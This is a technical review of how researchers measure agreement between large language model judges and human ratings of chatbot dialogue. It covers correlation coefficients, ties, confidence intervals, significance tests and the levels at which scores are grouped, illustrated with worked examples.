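# How well large language models agree with people when rating dialogue: correlation measures, unseen aspects and findings since 2023

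## What is compared: ratings of dialogue by people and by language models

Dialogue evaluation is the branch of natural language processing (NLP) that measures how well chatbots hold a conversation. The trusted method has long been to have people read conversations and rate them for qualities such as coherence. Since 2023, many researchers have instead given the conversations to large language models (LLMs), the kind of program that runs today's chatbots, with written instructions to return a numerical rating. To check whether these ratings are meaningful, researchers compare them with people's ratings of the same conversations. They usually report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

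An *evaluator* is any automatic method that scores the quality of a response or a whole conversation; many papers call it a "metric". An *LLM judge* is a large language model used as an evaluator, either prompted or trained further to score text. *Meta-evaluation* tests an evaluator by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same items. An *aspect*, which some papers call a "dimension", is one named quality that raters score, such as coherence or interestingness.

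### One conversation, two raters

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I want to learn to bake bread this winter." The chatbot replies, "Good idea! Have you baked anything before?" The user answers, "Only a banana cake, and it sank in the middle." The chatbot then writes, "Bread is a popular food made from flour and water." This dialogue has four turns, where a turn is one message from one speaker.

A person can rate this conversation at two levels. At turn level the item is a single response, read together with what came before it. The last message is at least about bread, but it ignores the sunken cake and tells the user nothing new, so our rater gives it 3 out of 5 for coherence and 1 for interestingness. At dialogue level the item is the whole conversation. The chatbot's first reply was a sensible one, and the rater settles on 4 for coherence and 2 for interestingness. An LLM judge then receives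 the same text and the same scale. Its scores might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Item | Aspect | Person | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last response | Coherence | 3 | 4 |
| Last response | Interestingness | 1 | 2 |
| Whole conversation | Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Whole conversation | Interestingness | 2 | 3 |

The instruction given to a model can be very short. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) showed commercial models the conversation so far and a response, and asked them to output only ratings from 1 to 5 of the response's relevance, specificity, interestingness, understandability and overall quality. For whole conversations, they asked about coherence, engagingness, diversity, informativeness and overall quality. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the ratings.

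In the table, the judge scores one point higher than the person in three cases out of four. One conversation can't show whether that difference is consistent or due to chance, or whether it matters, so a meta-evaluation needs many conversations. *FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the procedure. Several people rate each of *n* conversations for one aspect, and their average ratings are *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ. The evaluator gives the same conversations the scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The higher the correlation between the two lists, the better the evaluator has done on that aspect. The turn-level version uses responses instead of conversations.

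### Why researchers want automatic scores

Human rating is expensive, especially turn by turn. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) paid annotators to rate 400 conversations between people and four chatbots, each about 30 turns long, on eight aspects. Rating whole conversations cost $240. Rating them turn by turn cost $2,240, and the median time per conversation rose from under three minutes to about twenty. These figures cover only one rating per item, and an average needs several. A team comparing dozens of versions of a chatbot will not pay this for every version. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) observed in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* that researchers usually keep human evaluation for the end of a project and rely on automatic scores for earlier design decisions.

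Human ratings are also hard to reproduce, partly because there is no settled way of collecting them. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods that use crowdworkers and found that the best one depended on which chatbots they were comparing. Papers also often leave out details needed to repeat an evaluation. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched 177 NLP papers for human evaluations that other laboratories could repeat, and kept 116. Dialogue was one of the most common tasks in these papers. Fewer than 5% of the 116 gave enough public information for a repeat. The team wrote to every author, often several times, and ended with full details for 15 papers. They chose six experiments from these and found flaws in five.

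When laboratories repeat an evaluation, how closely the results match the original varies widely. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six earlier experiments, none on dialogue. In one, new raters judged the informativeness of summaries from four sources and ranked the sources in the original order. In another, new raters looked for errors in computer-written definitions of scientific terms, and only one of the three pairwise rankings between systems matched the original. The first experiment used seven raters and the second used two, which fits the pattern across the whole series of repeats that larger panels tend to give steadier results.

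An automatic evaluator reduces both problems, because each extra score costs little and another laboratory can run the same program on the same text.

### From shared words to reference-free evaluators

The first automatic scores in wide use for dialogue came from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which dates from 2002 and measures how many words and phrases a response shares with a *reference*, a model answer that a person wrote. For each phrase length *n*, let *P*ₙ be the share of the response's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU then combines these shares up to some maximum length *N*:

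BLEU-*N* = *b* × exp(*β*₁ log *P*₁ + … + *β*_N log *P*_N)

The weights *β* are usually equal, which makes the second factor a geometric mean, and *b* penalizes responses shorter than the reference.

This works tolerably for translation, because the source sentence limits what a good translation can contain. A conversation limits good replies much less. Suppose the reference for the last turn of the bread conversation is "Start with a simple loaf, they rarely sink." The reply "Did you open the oven door too early?" is helpful, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. The reply "Start with a simple tune on the piano" is nonsense, but four of its eight words and three of its seven two-word sequences match the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is the square root of 4/8 × 3/7, or about 0.46.

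Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared automatic scores such as BLEU with human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers to rate responses from 1 to 5, and kept the ratings of the 23 who agreed reasonably well with the rest. The volunteers rated responses to 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate responses, ranging from a random line to a reply by a person. On the Twitter conversations, the best version of BLEU had a correlation of about 0.36 with the human ratings. On the Ubuntu conversations, none of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with them. Disagreement among the raters does not explain these low correlations, since the average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95. BLEU was also more sensitive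 to length than people were. The average BLEU-1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.10 when a response differed from the reference by more than about six words in length, while the human ratings hardly changed.

In later experiments in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), word-overlap scores correlated even less with people's ratings and could not rank even four sources of responses in the order people preferred. Yeh and colleagues found, however, that word overlap does surprisingly well when the chatbots are weak, since a bad response from a weak system often consists of irrelevant words. METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also accepts synonyms, reached a correlation of 0.39 on one set of responses from fairly simple systems, but only between 0.01 and 0.18 on three sets that included responses from stronger systems.

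No set of references can include every good reply to a remark, so researchers turned to *reference-free* evaluators, which score a response without comparing it to a reference answer. Yeh and colleagues represent a general evaluator as a function of the conversation so far, the response and the reference, and a reference-free one as a function of only the first two. Every LLM judge that receives just a conversation and a list of aspects is reference-free in this sense.

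By 2021 there were many such evaluators, mostly built on language models far smaller than today's. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 of them, old and new, on ten sets of human ratings, and the results are a baseline for LLM judges. According to the summary in Zhang and colleagues' FineD-Eval paper, most reference-free evaluators reached Spearman correlations (which compare the order of two lists of scores) of around 0.3 to 0.6 at turn level, and under 0.2 at dialogue level. The turn-level range is too high for some sets. The best evaluators reached about 0.7 on easier sets, but on the turn-level ratings in FED, a 2020 collection of rated conversations with two strong chatbots of the time, only one of the twelve evaluators that Yeh and colleagues tried exceeded 0.3, and none of the others reached 0.2. The dialogue-level figure is more accurate, although two evaluators exceeded it on FED's ratings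 of whole conversations, DynaEval at 0.55 and FED's own metric at 0.32. On a larger set of 2,200 conversations, no evaluator exceeded 0.14.

### The step from correlation to replacement

Researchers want a judge whose ratings correlate highly with people's mainly so that it can rate dialogues that no person has rated. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in this way for their 2023 comparison of 30 language models. They wanted ratings on the same five aspects for every set of conversations, but five of their six dialogue-level sets had no human ratings for any of these aspects. GPT-4 supplied the missing ratings, and they ran it five times to imitate several crowdworkers. They chose this method because earlier studies had found GPT-4's judgement to be on a par with people's, at a lower price. They added that its ratings might contain biases.

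In the 2025 reproducibility exercise, Belz and colleagues used LLMs to help decide between conflicting human ratings. When a repeat of a human evaluation contradicted the original, they had LLMs rate the same items and checked which group of people the models agreed with. For the scientific definitions, the models' scores for the three systems correlated at 0.98 with the original ratings and at −0.16 with the repeat. The organisers concluded that the original was more likely to be near the truth, but said this did not make the repeat a bad experiment.

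Both uses depend on an inference. It starts from an observation, that a judge's scores correlate well with human ratings on some set of test dialogues, and it ends with the conclusion that the judge's scores can stand in for people's. Four premises have to carry it from one to the other:

1. Averaged human ratings measure quality.
2. The chosen coefficient, at the chosen level, captures agreement.
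3. The judge's score for an aspect reflects that aspect and not something that goes with it.
4. The test dialogues and aspects resemble those on which people will use the judge.

If any of these is false, the correlation is still a fact about the test set, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

When three raters give the remark about flour and water a 1, a 2 and a 3 for interestingness, researchers record a 2 and treat it as the right answer in the meta-evaluation. Belz and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if the reliability of the human ratings is unknown, so is the reliability of any evaluator checked against them.

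A coefficient reduces two lists of ratings to one number, and different coefficients preserve different information. A model that always rates one point higher than a person correlates perfectly with that person but never gives the same rating. Whether this counts as agreement depends on what the ratings are for. The coefficient also depends on whether the lists contain ratings of single responses, ratings of whole conversations or averages for each chatbot.

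The third premise is needed because good qualities tend to occur together. In the bread conversation, the last message is both less coherent and less interesting than it could be. A judge that detected only the incoherence, and lowered every score because of it, would still give a believable score for interestingness. Over many conversations, its scores could correlate fairly well with people's ratings on an aspect it never assessed.

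The fourth concerns using the judge on new chatbots and new aspects. The human ratings in FED cover conversations from 2020 or earlier, on a fixed list of aspects. A developer in 2026 may want to score a far more fluent chatbot on an aspect that no one has asked raters about, such as whether it gives a nervous baker the right amount of encouragement. The correlation on FED is evidence about that case only to the extent that the old conversations and aspects resemble the new ones.

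## Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation

Most papers on LLM judges use the Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation coefficient to measure agreement with human ratings. The same judge can look better or worse depending on which one a paper reports. In the formulas below, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are again the judge's scores, but the average human ratings are now *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, because *r* usually stands for a correlation.

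### What each coefficient keeps

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the pairs of ratings lie to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

Here *h̄* and *s̄* are the averages of the two lists. A product in the numerator is positive when people and the judge both rate an item above their own average, or both below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the human ratings are yes or no, this is the point-biserial correlation, which needs extra care if the fault being rated is rare.

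Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks. The lowest score in each list becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. Ranking keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps between them.

Kendall's coefficient, written τ (tau), compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if people and the judge agree on which item is better, and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and no ties,

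τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Kendall's coefficient also ignores the gaps between scores, and it counts every reversed pair equally, however far apart the two items are ranked. Suppose people rank five responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One judge ranks the same responses 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, which puts people's favourite last. A second judge ranks them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. Both judges reverse four of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.2 for both. Spearman's coefficient is 0 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second.

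Adding a constant to every score changes none of the three coefficients, so a judge that always scores two points too high can still reach a correlation of 1. This matters if, for example, a developer plans to release any chatbot that scores above 4. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports the mean absolute error (the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade) alongside correlations. It also measures how often the judge and the human graders agree on whether an answer passes.

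The next table uses invented numbers to show a two-point offset and two other distortions. In every row, people's ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale.

| Judge's scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall (τ-b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 5.0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The judge in the middle row puts the responses in the right order but gives the four weaker ones nearly equal scores. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 because they depend only on order. Pearson's coefficient has a numerator of 4.2, and the two sums under the root are 10 and 2.788, so it equals 4.2 / √27.88, or about 0.80.

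The same thing happens with real evaluators. In *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, Graham and Baldwin (2014) compared AMBER and TerrorCat, two evaluators of machine translation that tied for the highest Spearman correlation in a competition, at 0.965. AMBER's Pearson correlation was 0.881 and TerrorCat's was 0.971. Most of the difference came from the translation system that people had rated lowest.

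Pearson's sensitivity to the size of gaps between scores can also mislead. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one extreme point to a noisy set of invented scores, and Pearson's coefficient rose to 0.99 while Kendall's was 0.82. A few gibberish responses in a set of dialogue ratings could inflate Pearson's coefficient in the same way, though less, since any judge will score them low.

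The three coefficients differ slightly in stability, though none is best for every purpose. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared them using 32 evaluators, 18 of them prompted LLMs, and 30 sets of human ratings, 12 of them for dialogue. They repeatedly split each set in half, ranked the evaluators on each half and measured how well the two rankings matched. With all items pooled, the match averaged 0.774 for Pearson, 0.770 for Spearman and 0.753 for Kendall. Pearson was therefore the most stable by a small margin, but a stable ranking is not necessarily correct.

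### Ties

The judge in the last row of the table never reverses a pair, but it uses only two different scores, so four of the ten pairs are tied. For Spearman's coefficient, each tied item gets the average of the ranks the tied items occupy. The judge's ranks are therefore 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4 and 4, and applying Pearson's formula to the ranks gives 7.5 / √(10 × 7.5), or 0.866.

Many textbooks give a shortcut, in which *d*ᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks:

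1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In this example the squared differences add up to 2.5 and the shortcut gives 0.875, which is wrong because the shortcut is valid only when neither list contains ties. The error is small here but can be much larger. If a judge gives all five responses the same score, the shortcut returns 0.5, even though the scores don't distinguish between the responses. Gao and colleagues define Spearman's coefficient with the shortcut and don't warn about ties.

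Kendall's coefficient has several versions that treat ties differently. The most common, τ-b, is

τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D* + *T*ₕ)(*C* + *D* + *T*ₛ)]

where *T*ₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings and *T*ₛ the number tied only in the judge's scores. Our judge has six concordant pairs, no discordant ones and four ties, so τ-b is 6 / √(6 × 10), or 0.775. A version that divides by all ten pairs gives 0.6, and one that drops tied pairs altogether gives 1.

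Ties matter because LLM judges produce them often. A judge that rates 125 dialogues with whole numbers from 1 to 5 must tie at least 1,500 of the 7,750 pairs, even if it uses the five scores equally often. In practice, judges favour some scores over others, which produces more ties. In Gao and colleagues' data, single ratings from GPT-4 Turbo on a 1–5 scale tied 45% of the time on average. Averaging ten ratings per item reduced this to 18%, and averaging ten ratings on a 0–100 scale reduced it to 2%. Weighting each possible rating by the probability that the model assigns to it also gives finer scores.

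Averaging several people's ratings of each item reduces ties, because the average can fall between whole numbers. A judge with coarse scores is then at a disadvantage. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of LLM judges for Russian text, notes that in small samples repeated ranks limit how high Spearman's coefficient can go, even when the judge agrees with the expert. In our example, no judge restricted to two scores could exceed 0.866.

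An offset can also create ties. If a judge's ratings are two points higher than human ratings but the scale stops at 5, human ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Spearman's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.89, whereas the same offset on a longer scale would leave it unchanged.

Dropping tied pairs can instead make the correlation too high. In *Granuscore* (2026), which concerns how specific an answer is, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest Kendall correlation of the methods compared. *Granuscore* warns against taking this at face value, because the model often gave several answers the same score, and excluding those ties removed the harder comparisons.

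Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed giving evaluators credit for tying items that people also tie. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of all pairs that the evaluator either orders correctly or correctly ties. They illustrate it with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. An evaluator that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets one pair wrong, while one that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets six wrong because it ranks items that people tied. Their τ-b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77, but their pairwise accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60. The case for counting ties is convincing in translation, where expert raters count errors and two flawless translations really are equal. Most dialogue ratings, however, use scales such as 1–5, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the argument applies there, because two responses with the same score may still differ in quality.

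If a judge gives every item the same score, the correlation is undefined. Every *s*ᵢ − *s̄* is then 0, so Pearson's formula becomes 0 divided by 0, as do the formulas for Spearman's coefficient and τ-b. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 for consistency to all 100 summaries from one system. Identical scores can also have a technical cause. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested ways of reading scores from the prompts of G-Eval, an LLM judge from 2023, on seven models and four aspects. When the score came from the first token (unit of text) of each answer option and every option began with a space, all 1,600 summaries received the same score in each of the 28 combinations of model and aspect.

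When researchers average correlations over many small groups, they usually leave out the undefined ones, which makes these easy to overlook. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed that this can be exploited by rounding the scores of a strong translation evaluator into a few coarse categories. Rounding made the scores constant within many of the harder groups, so those groups dropped out and the average correlation rose sharply, although the scores contained less information.

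### Sampling error

A correlation calculated on one set of dialogues is an estimate, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, from a method that would capture the true correlation in about 95% of repeated samples. For Pearson's coefficient, the standard formula is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts *r* to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts back:

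tanh(arctanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3))

The dialogue-level part of FED has *n* = 125 items. If *r* = 0.5, arctanh(*r*) is 0.549 and the margin is 0.177. The limits, 0.372 and 0.727, convert back to correlations of 0.36 and 0.62. A reported correlation of 0.50 on these dialogues is therefore consistent with either a rather weak judge or a fairly good one. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many dialogues.

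Spearman's coefficient needs a slightly larger margin. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a correction that multiplies the margin by √(1 + *r*²/2), so the interval for a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.35 to 0.63. By the same method, the evaluator DynaEval's Spearman correlation of 0.55 on FED's conversations has an interval of about 0.40 to 0.67.

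These intervals are approximate because Fisher's formula assumes normally distributed scores, and ratings from 1 to 5 cannot be normally distributed. A *bootstrap* avoids this assumption. It draws *n* items at random from the original *n*, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the correlation on this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form the interval.

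A bootstrap confidence interval for a correlation reflects only the variation in what is resampled. Deutsch, Dror and Roth divided summarization systems and documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation found on the other. Intervals made by resampling only the documents contained it 58% to 73% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for intervals made by resampling both documents and systems. For dialogue, this implies that an interval made by resampling only 125 conversations with the same few chatbots understates the uncertainty about the correlation for new chatbots.

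### Comparing two judges

Researchers who introduce a new judge usually want to show that it correlates better with people than an older one. Graham and Baldwin explain why checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, or whether only one correlation differs significantly from zero, does not establish this. Both judges scored the same items, so their errors are related. If a set happens to contain several confusing dialogues, both correlations will probably fall, and the difference between them will vary less than either one does.

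The Williams test takes this into account. Let *a* be the correlation between people and the new judge, *b* the correlation between people and the old judge, and *c* the correlation between the two judges. The test statistic is

*t* = (*a* − *b*) √[(*n* − 1)(1 + *c*)] / √[2*K*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + (*a* + *b*)²(1 − *c*)³/4]

with *K* = 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² + 2*abc*. Researchers compare *t* with Student's *t*-distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom to obtain a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true correlations were equal.

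Suppose a new judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.60 on 125 dialogues, and an old judge's at 0.50. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.70 and 0.36 to 0.62, overlap heavily. The evidence of a real difference is still strong if the two judges' scores correlate with each other at 0.9 (*t* = 3.1, *p* about 0.002), but weak if they correlate at only 0.5 (*t* = 1.4, *p* about 0.16). Readers need the correlation between the judges to tell these cases apart, and few papers report it.

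With small samples, even large differences between correlations can be inconclusive. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, had two people and two LLMs rate chatbot responses, and used the Williams test on 40 of them. DeepSeek-R1's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.309 with one annotator's, against 0.015 for BLEU, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.179). A non-significant difference between a human rater and an LLM on so few items is therefore poor evidence that the two are interchangeable.

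The Williams test also assumes normally distributed scores, and it often misses differences between low correlations. Deutsch, Dror and Roth applied it to 231 pairs of translation evaluators, whose correlations with people averaged about 0.9, and found 81 significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only 3 remained. They recommend a permutation test, which puts both evaluators' scores on a common scale, randomly swaps scores between the evaluators many times and counts how often the swaps produce a difference as large as the real one.

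Another option is a paired bootstrap, which recalculates both correlations on each resample and records the difference. *Scoring the Wrong Question* used 10,000 resamples and drew whole documents to keep all the summaries of each article together. For turn-level ratings, the equivalent is to draw whole conversations.

Comparing many judges also raises the risk of false positives. Thirty-two evaluators form 496 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 25 of these would appear to differ even if all the evaluators were equally good. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) therefore adjusted their *p*-values when they compared LLM judges of fiction using the Williams test in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant.

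### The same symbol for different coefficients

Papers use the same symbol for different correlation coefficients, so readers comparing results need to check which coefficient each paper uses. The symbol ρ (rho) usually means Spearman's, as in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own output. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives *r*ₛ as an alternative symbol for Spearman's. But Zhang and colleagues, who compare 30 language models as dialogue evaluators, use ρ for Pearson's. Deutsch, Dror and Roth use it for the true correlation that a sample estimates, whichever coefficient that is. Gao and colleagues use it for Spearman's in most of their paper but for something else in an appendix, where they warn of the change in a footnote.

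The name "Kendall" can also refer to different versions of the measure. According to *Ties Matter*, the annual competition for translation evaluators used four versions between 2010 and 2022, at one point returning to an earlier one.

Comparing different coefficients can suggest an improvement where there is none. In the summarization study in which GPT-4 gave one system full marks throughout, GPT-4's consistency scores for another system's 100 summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.449 with human ratings, a Pearson correlation of 0.597 and a Kendall correlation of 0.433. If one paper reported the Pearson figure and another the Spearman figure, GPT-4's agreement with people would appear to differ by 0.15, even though the scores were the same. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews evaluation methods and points out that papers also differ in their data, their significance tests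 and the number and quality of their human ratings. Two published correlations are directly comparable only if they use the same coefficient on the same items and human ratings, grouped in the same way.

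## Turn level, dialogue level and system level

Papers on dialogue evaluation report "turn-level", "dialogue-level" and "system-level" correlations, using the word "level" for two separate choices. One is what people and the judge rate, either single responses (turn level) or whole conversations (dialogue level). The other is how researchers group the scores before calculating a correlation. "System level" concerns only the grouping, because raters usually score responses or conversations and researchers then average the scores for each chatbot.

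### Four ways to group the same scores

Suppose a weak and a strong chatbot each answer the same three messages, and people and a judge rate the six responses (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Weak chatbot: people | Weak chatbot: judge | Strong chatbot: people | Strong chatbot: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The judge always rates the strong chatbot higher, as people do, but it ranks each chatbot's responses in the reverse of people's order. Spearman's coefficient is 0.54 if we pool all six responses. It is −1 within each chatbot, 1 within each message, and 1 on the two chatbots' averages, which are 1.5 and 4.5 for both people and the judge.

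The pooled figure is positive because the gap between the chatbots outweighs the errors within them. The covariance (the average product of the two lists' deviations from their means) makes this visible, since it splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = covariance between chatbots + average covariance within chatbots

Here that is 2.25 − 0.17 = 2.08. Pearson's coefficient, which is based on the covariance, is 0.86 for the pooled responses, and Kendall's is 0.20.

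*N* systems each respond to *M* contexts, where a context is the conversation so far. Let *c* be any of the three coefficients. The next table follows the definitions in Gao and colleagues. Its last column applies them to the Topical-Chat ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used to test their evaluator, USR. The ratings cover responses from five sources to 60 contexts.

| Grouping | Calculation | Topical-Chat ratings |
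|---|---|---|
| Pooled | *c* over all *N* × *M* responses | One correlation over 300 responses |
| Within context | *c* over the *N* responses to each context, then the average | 60 correlations over 5 responses each |
| Within system | *c* over the *M* responses of each system, then the average | 5 correlations over 60 responses each |
| System averages | *c* over the *N* systems' average scores | One correlation over 5 averages |

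The names for these groupings are inconsistent. Gao and colleagues call the within-system calculation "item level", while Deutsch and colleagues use "group by item" for the within-context one. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the pooled calculation "summary level" and the within-context one "sample level". *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (2024) calls these two "dataset level" and "pair level". Gao and colleagues also complain that some papers do not clearly describe their grouping. A column headed "turn level" identifies what people rated, but readers may have to look elsewhere to find out how the scores were grouped.

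### Which number serves which use

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a study of translation evaluators, argues that a measure's meaning and intended use should determine whether it counts as system-level. The same principle helps in deciding how to group dialogue ratings.

A developer who wants to rank chatbots needs the correlation on system averages. This is often far higher than the correlation on single items, because random errors in a judge's scores cancel out over many conversations. In Yeh and colleagues' comparison, the 2021 evaluator FlowScore had the highest correlation with people on a set of 2,200 conversations, at only 0.14, but its correlation on the chatbots' averages was 0.90.

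Averaging over many responses does not remove errors that affect all of one chatbot's responses. A judge that favours long answers, for example, will overrate a wordy chatbot however many conversations it reads. The best evaluator of single responses can therefore rate systems poorly. BERTScore compares a response with a reference using a language model's representations of words. On responses to Twitter messages, it had the highest turn-level Spearman correlation, 0.34, but only 0.27 on system averages. GRADE, which models how topics develop from the context to the response, had 0.12 at turn level and 0.61 at system level.

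System-level correlations are also computed from very few data points. Yeh and colleagues' text lists 20 systems for FlowScore's set and 11 for the Twitter set, but the significance marks in their tables fit 11 for FlowScore's set and 20 for the Twitter set. With 11 systems, an approximate 95% confidence interval for FlowScore's correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.57 to 0.98. Two of their other sets contain only two systems each, so every system-level correlation on those sets is either 1 or −1. On one of them, BLEU has a turn-level Spearman correlation of 0.002 and a system-level correlation of 1.

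A perfect system-level correlation on five systems can overstate how well an evaluator agrees with people. Mehri and Eskenazi reported Spearman correlations for USR of 0.42 at turn level and 1.0 at system level on Topical-Chat. Four of the five sources of responses were the same model with different settings for choosing words, and people gave their responses average scores between 2.29 and 2.76 out of 5. The fifth source was a person, whose responses averaged 4.80. An evaluator that scored the person's responses higher and the four versions of the model identically would have a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.99. A Spearman correlation of 1.0 also requires the right order among the four versions, but two of their averages differ by only 0.01, so the order from human ratings is partly arbitrary.

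The within-context correlation is the right measure when a judge has to choose the best of several replies to one message. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge for this use on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate responses to each prompt. Landesberg compared the judge's scores with a stored reference score for each response, not with new human ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.47 when all the responses were pooled, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which is similar to grouping by context. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the judge could do fairly well on the pooled measure without being good at telling the four candidates apart.

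Landesberg then had the judge pick a response for each prompt and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21%, and the judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking. Ties were part of the problem, because the judge gave identical scores to about 67% of pairs even though it could use any score from 0 to 100. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although the gain was less dependable with four candidates.

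Within-context correlations can also be undefined, because each group contains only one response per system and it is fairly common for all the scores in a group to tie. Deutsch and colleagues point out that undefined correlations occur most often with this grouping.

The pooled correlation is the relevant one for filtering a large collection of dialogues, because filtering compares items from different contexts and often from different chatbots. If all the dialogues come from one chatbot, the within-system correlation is a better guide. In the invented example, the judge ranks the strong chatbot's best response as its worst, so a team that used the judge to filter that chatbot's responses would delete the best one first.

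Pooling can also reward an evaluator that ignores the response. Translation researchers test for this with "sentinel" evaluators, which see only part of the input. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that reads the source sentence but not the translation. It came 13th under one way of ranking evaluators and 25th under three others. Because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, it can score well only on a measure that compares translations of different sentences. The equivalent for dialogue would be a judge that reads the conversation so far and predicts how well chatbots usually respond to it. Such a judge could have a respectable pooled correlation even though it couldn't tell a good reply from a bad one in the same conversation.

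### Gao and colleagues' comparison of twelve measures

Four groupings and three coefficients give twelve possible measures. Gao and colleagues compared all twelve using their 32 evaluators' scores and 30 sets of human ratings from six datasets. Each measure ranked the evaluators differently, and changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing only the coefficient.

They judged the measures by three criteria. *Discriminative power* is a measure's ability to tell two evaluators apart. For each of the 496 pairs of evaluators, they ran a permutation test of the difference between the two correlations and averaged the *p*-values, so lower is better. *Ranking consistency* is how well the rankings from two halves of a set match, as in the previous section, so higher is better. The table gives averages over all 30 sets for two of the coefficients.

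| Grouping | Average *p*-value, Pearson | Average *p*-value, Spearman | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Within context | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| Within system | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.653 | 0.643 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.698 | 0.485 |

Pooled Pearson came first on both criteria, and Kendall's coefficient on system averages had the weakest discriminative power, with an average *p*-value of 0.381.

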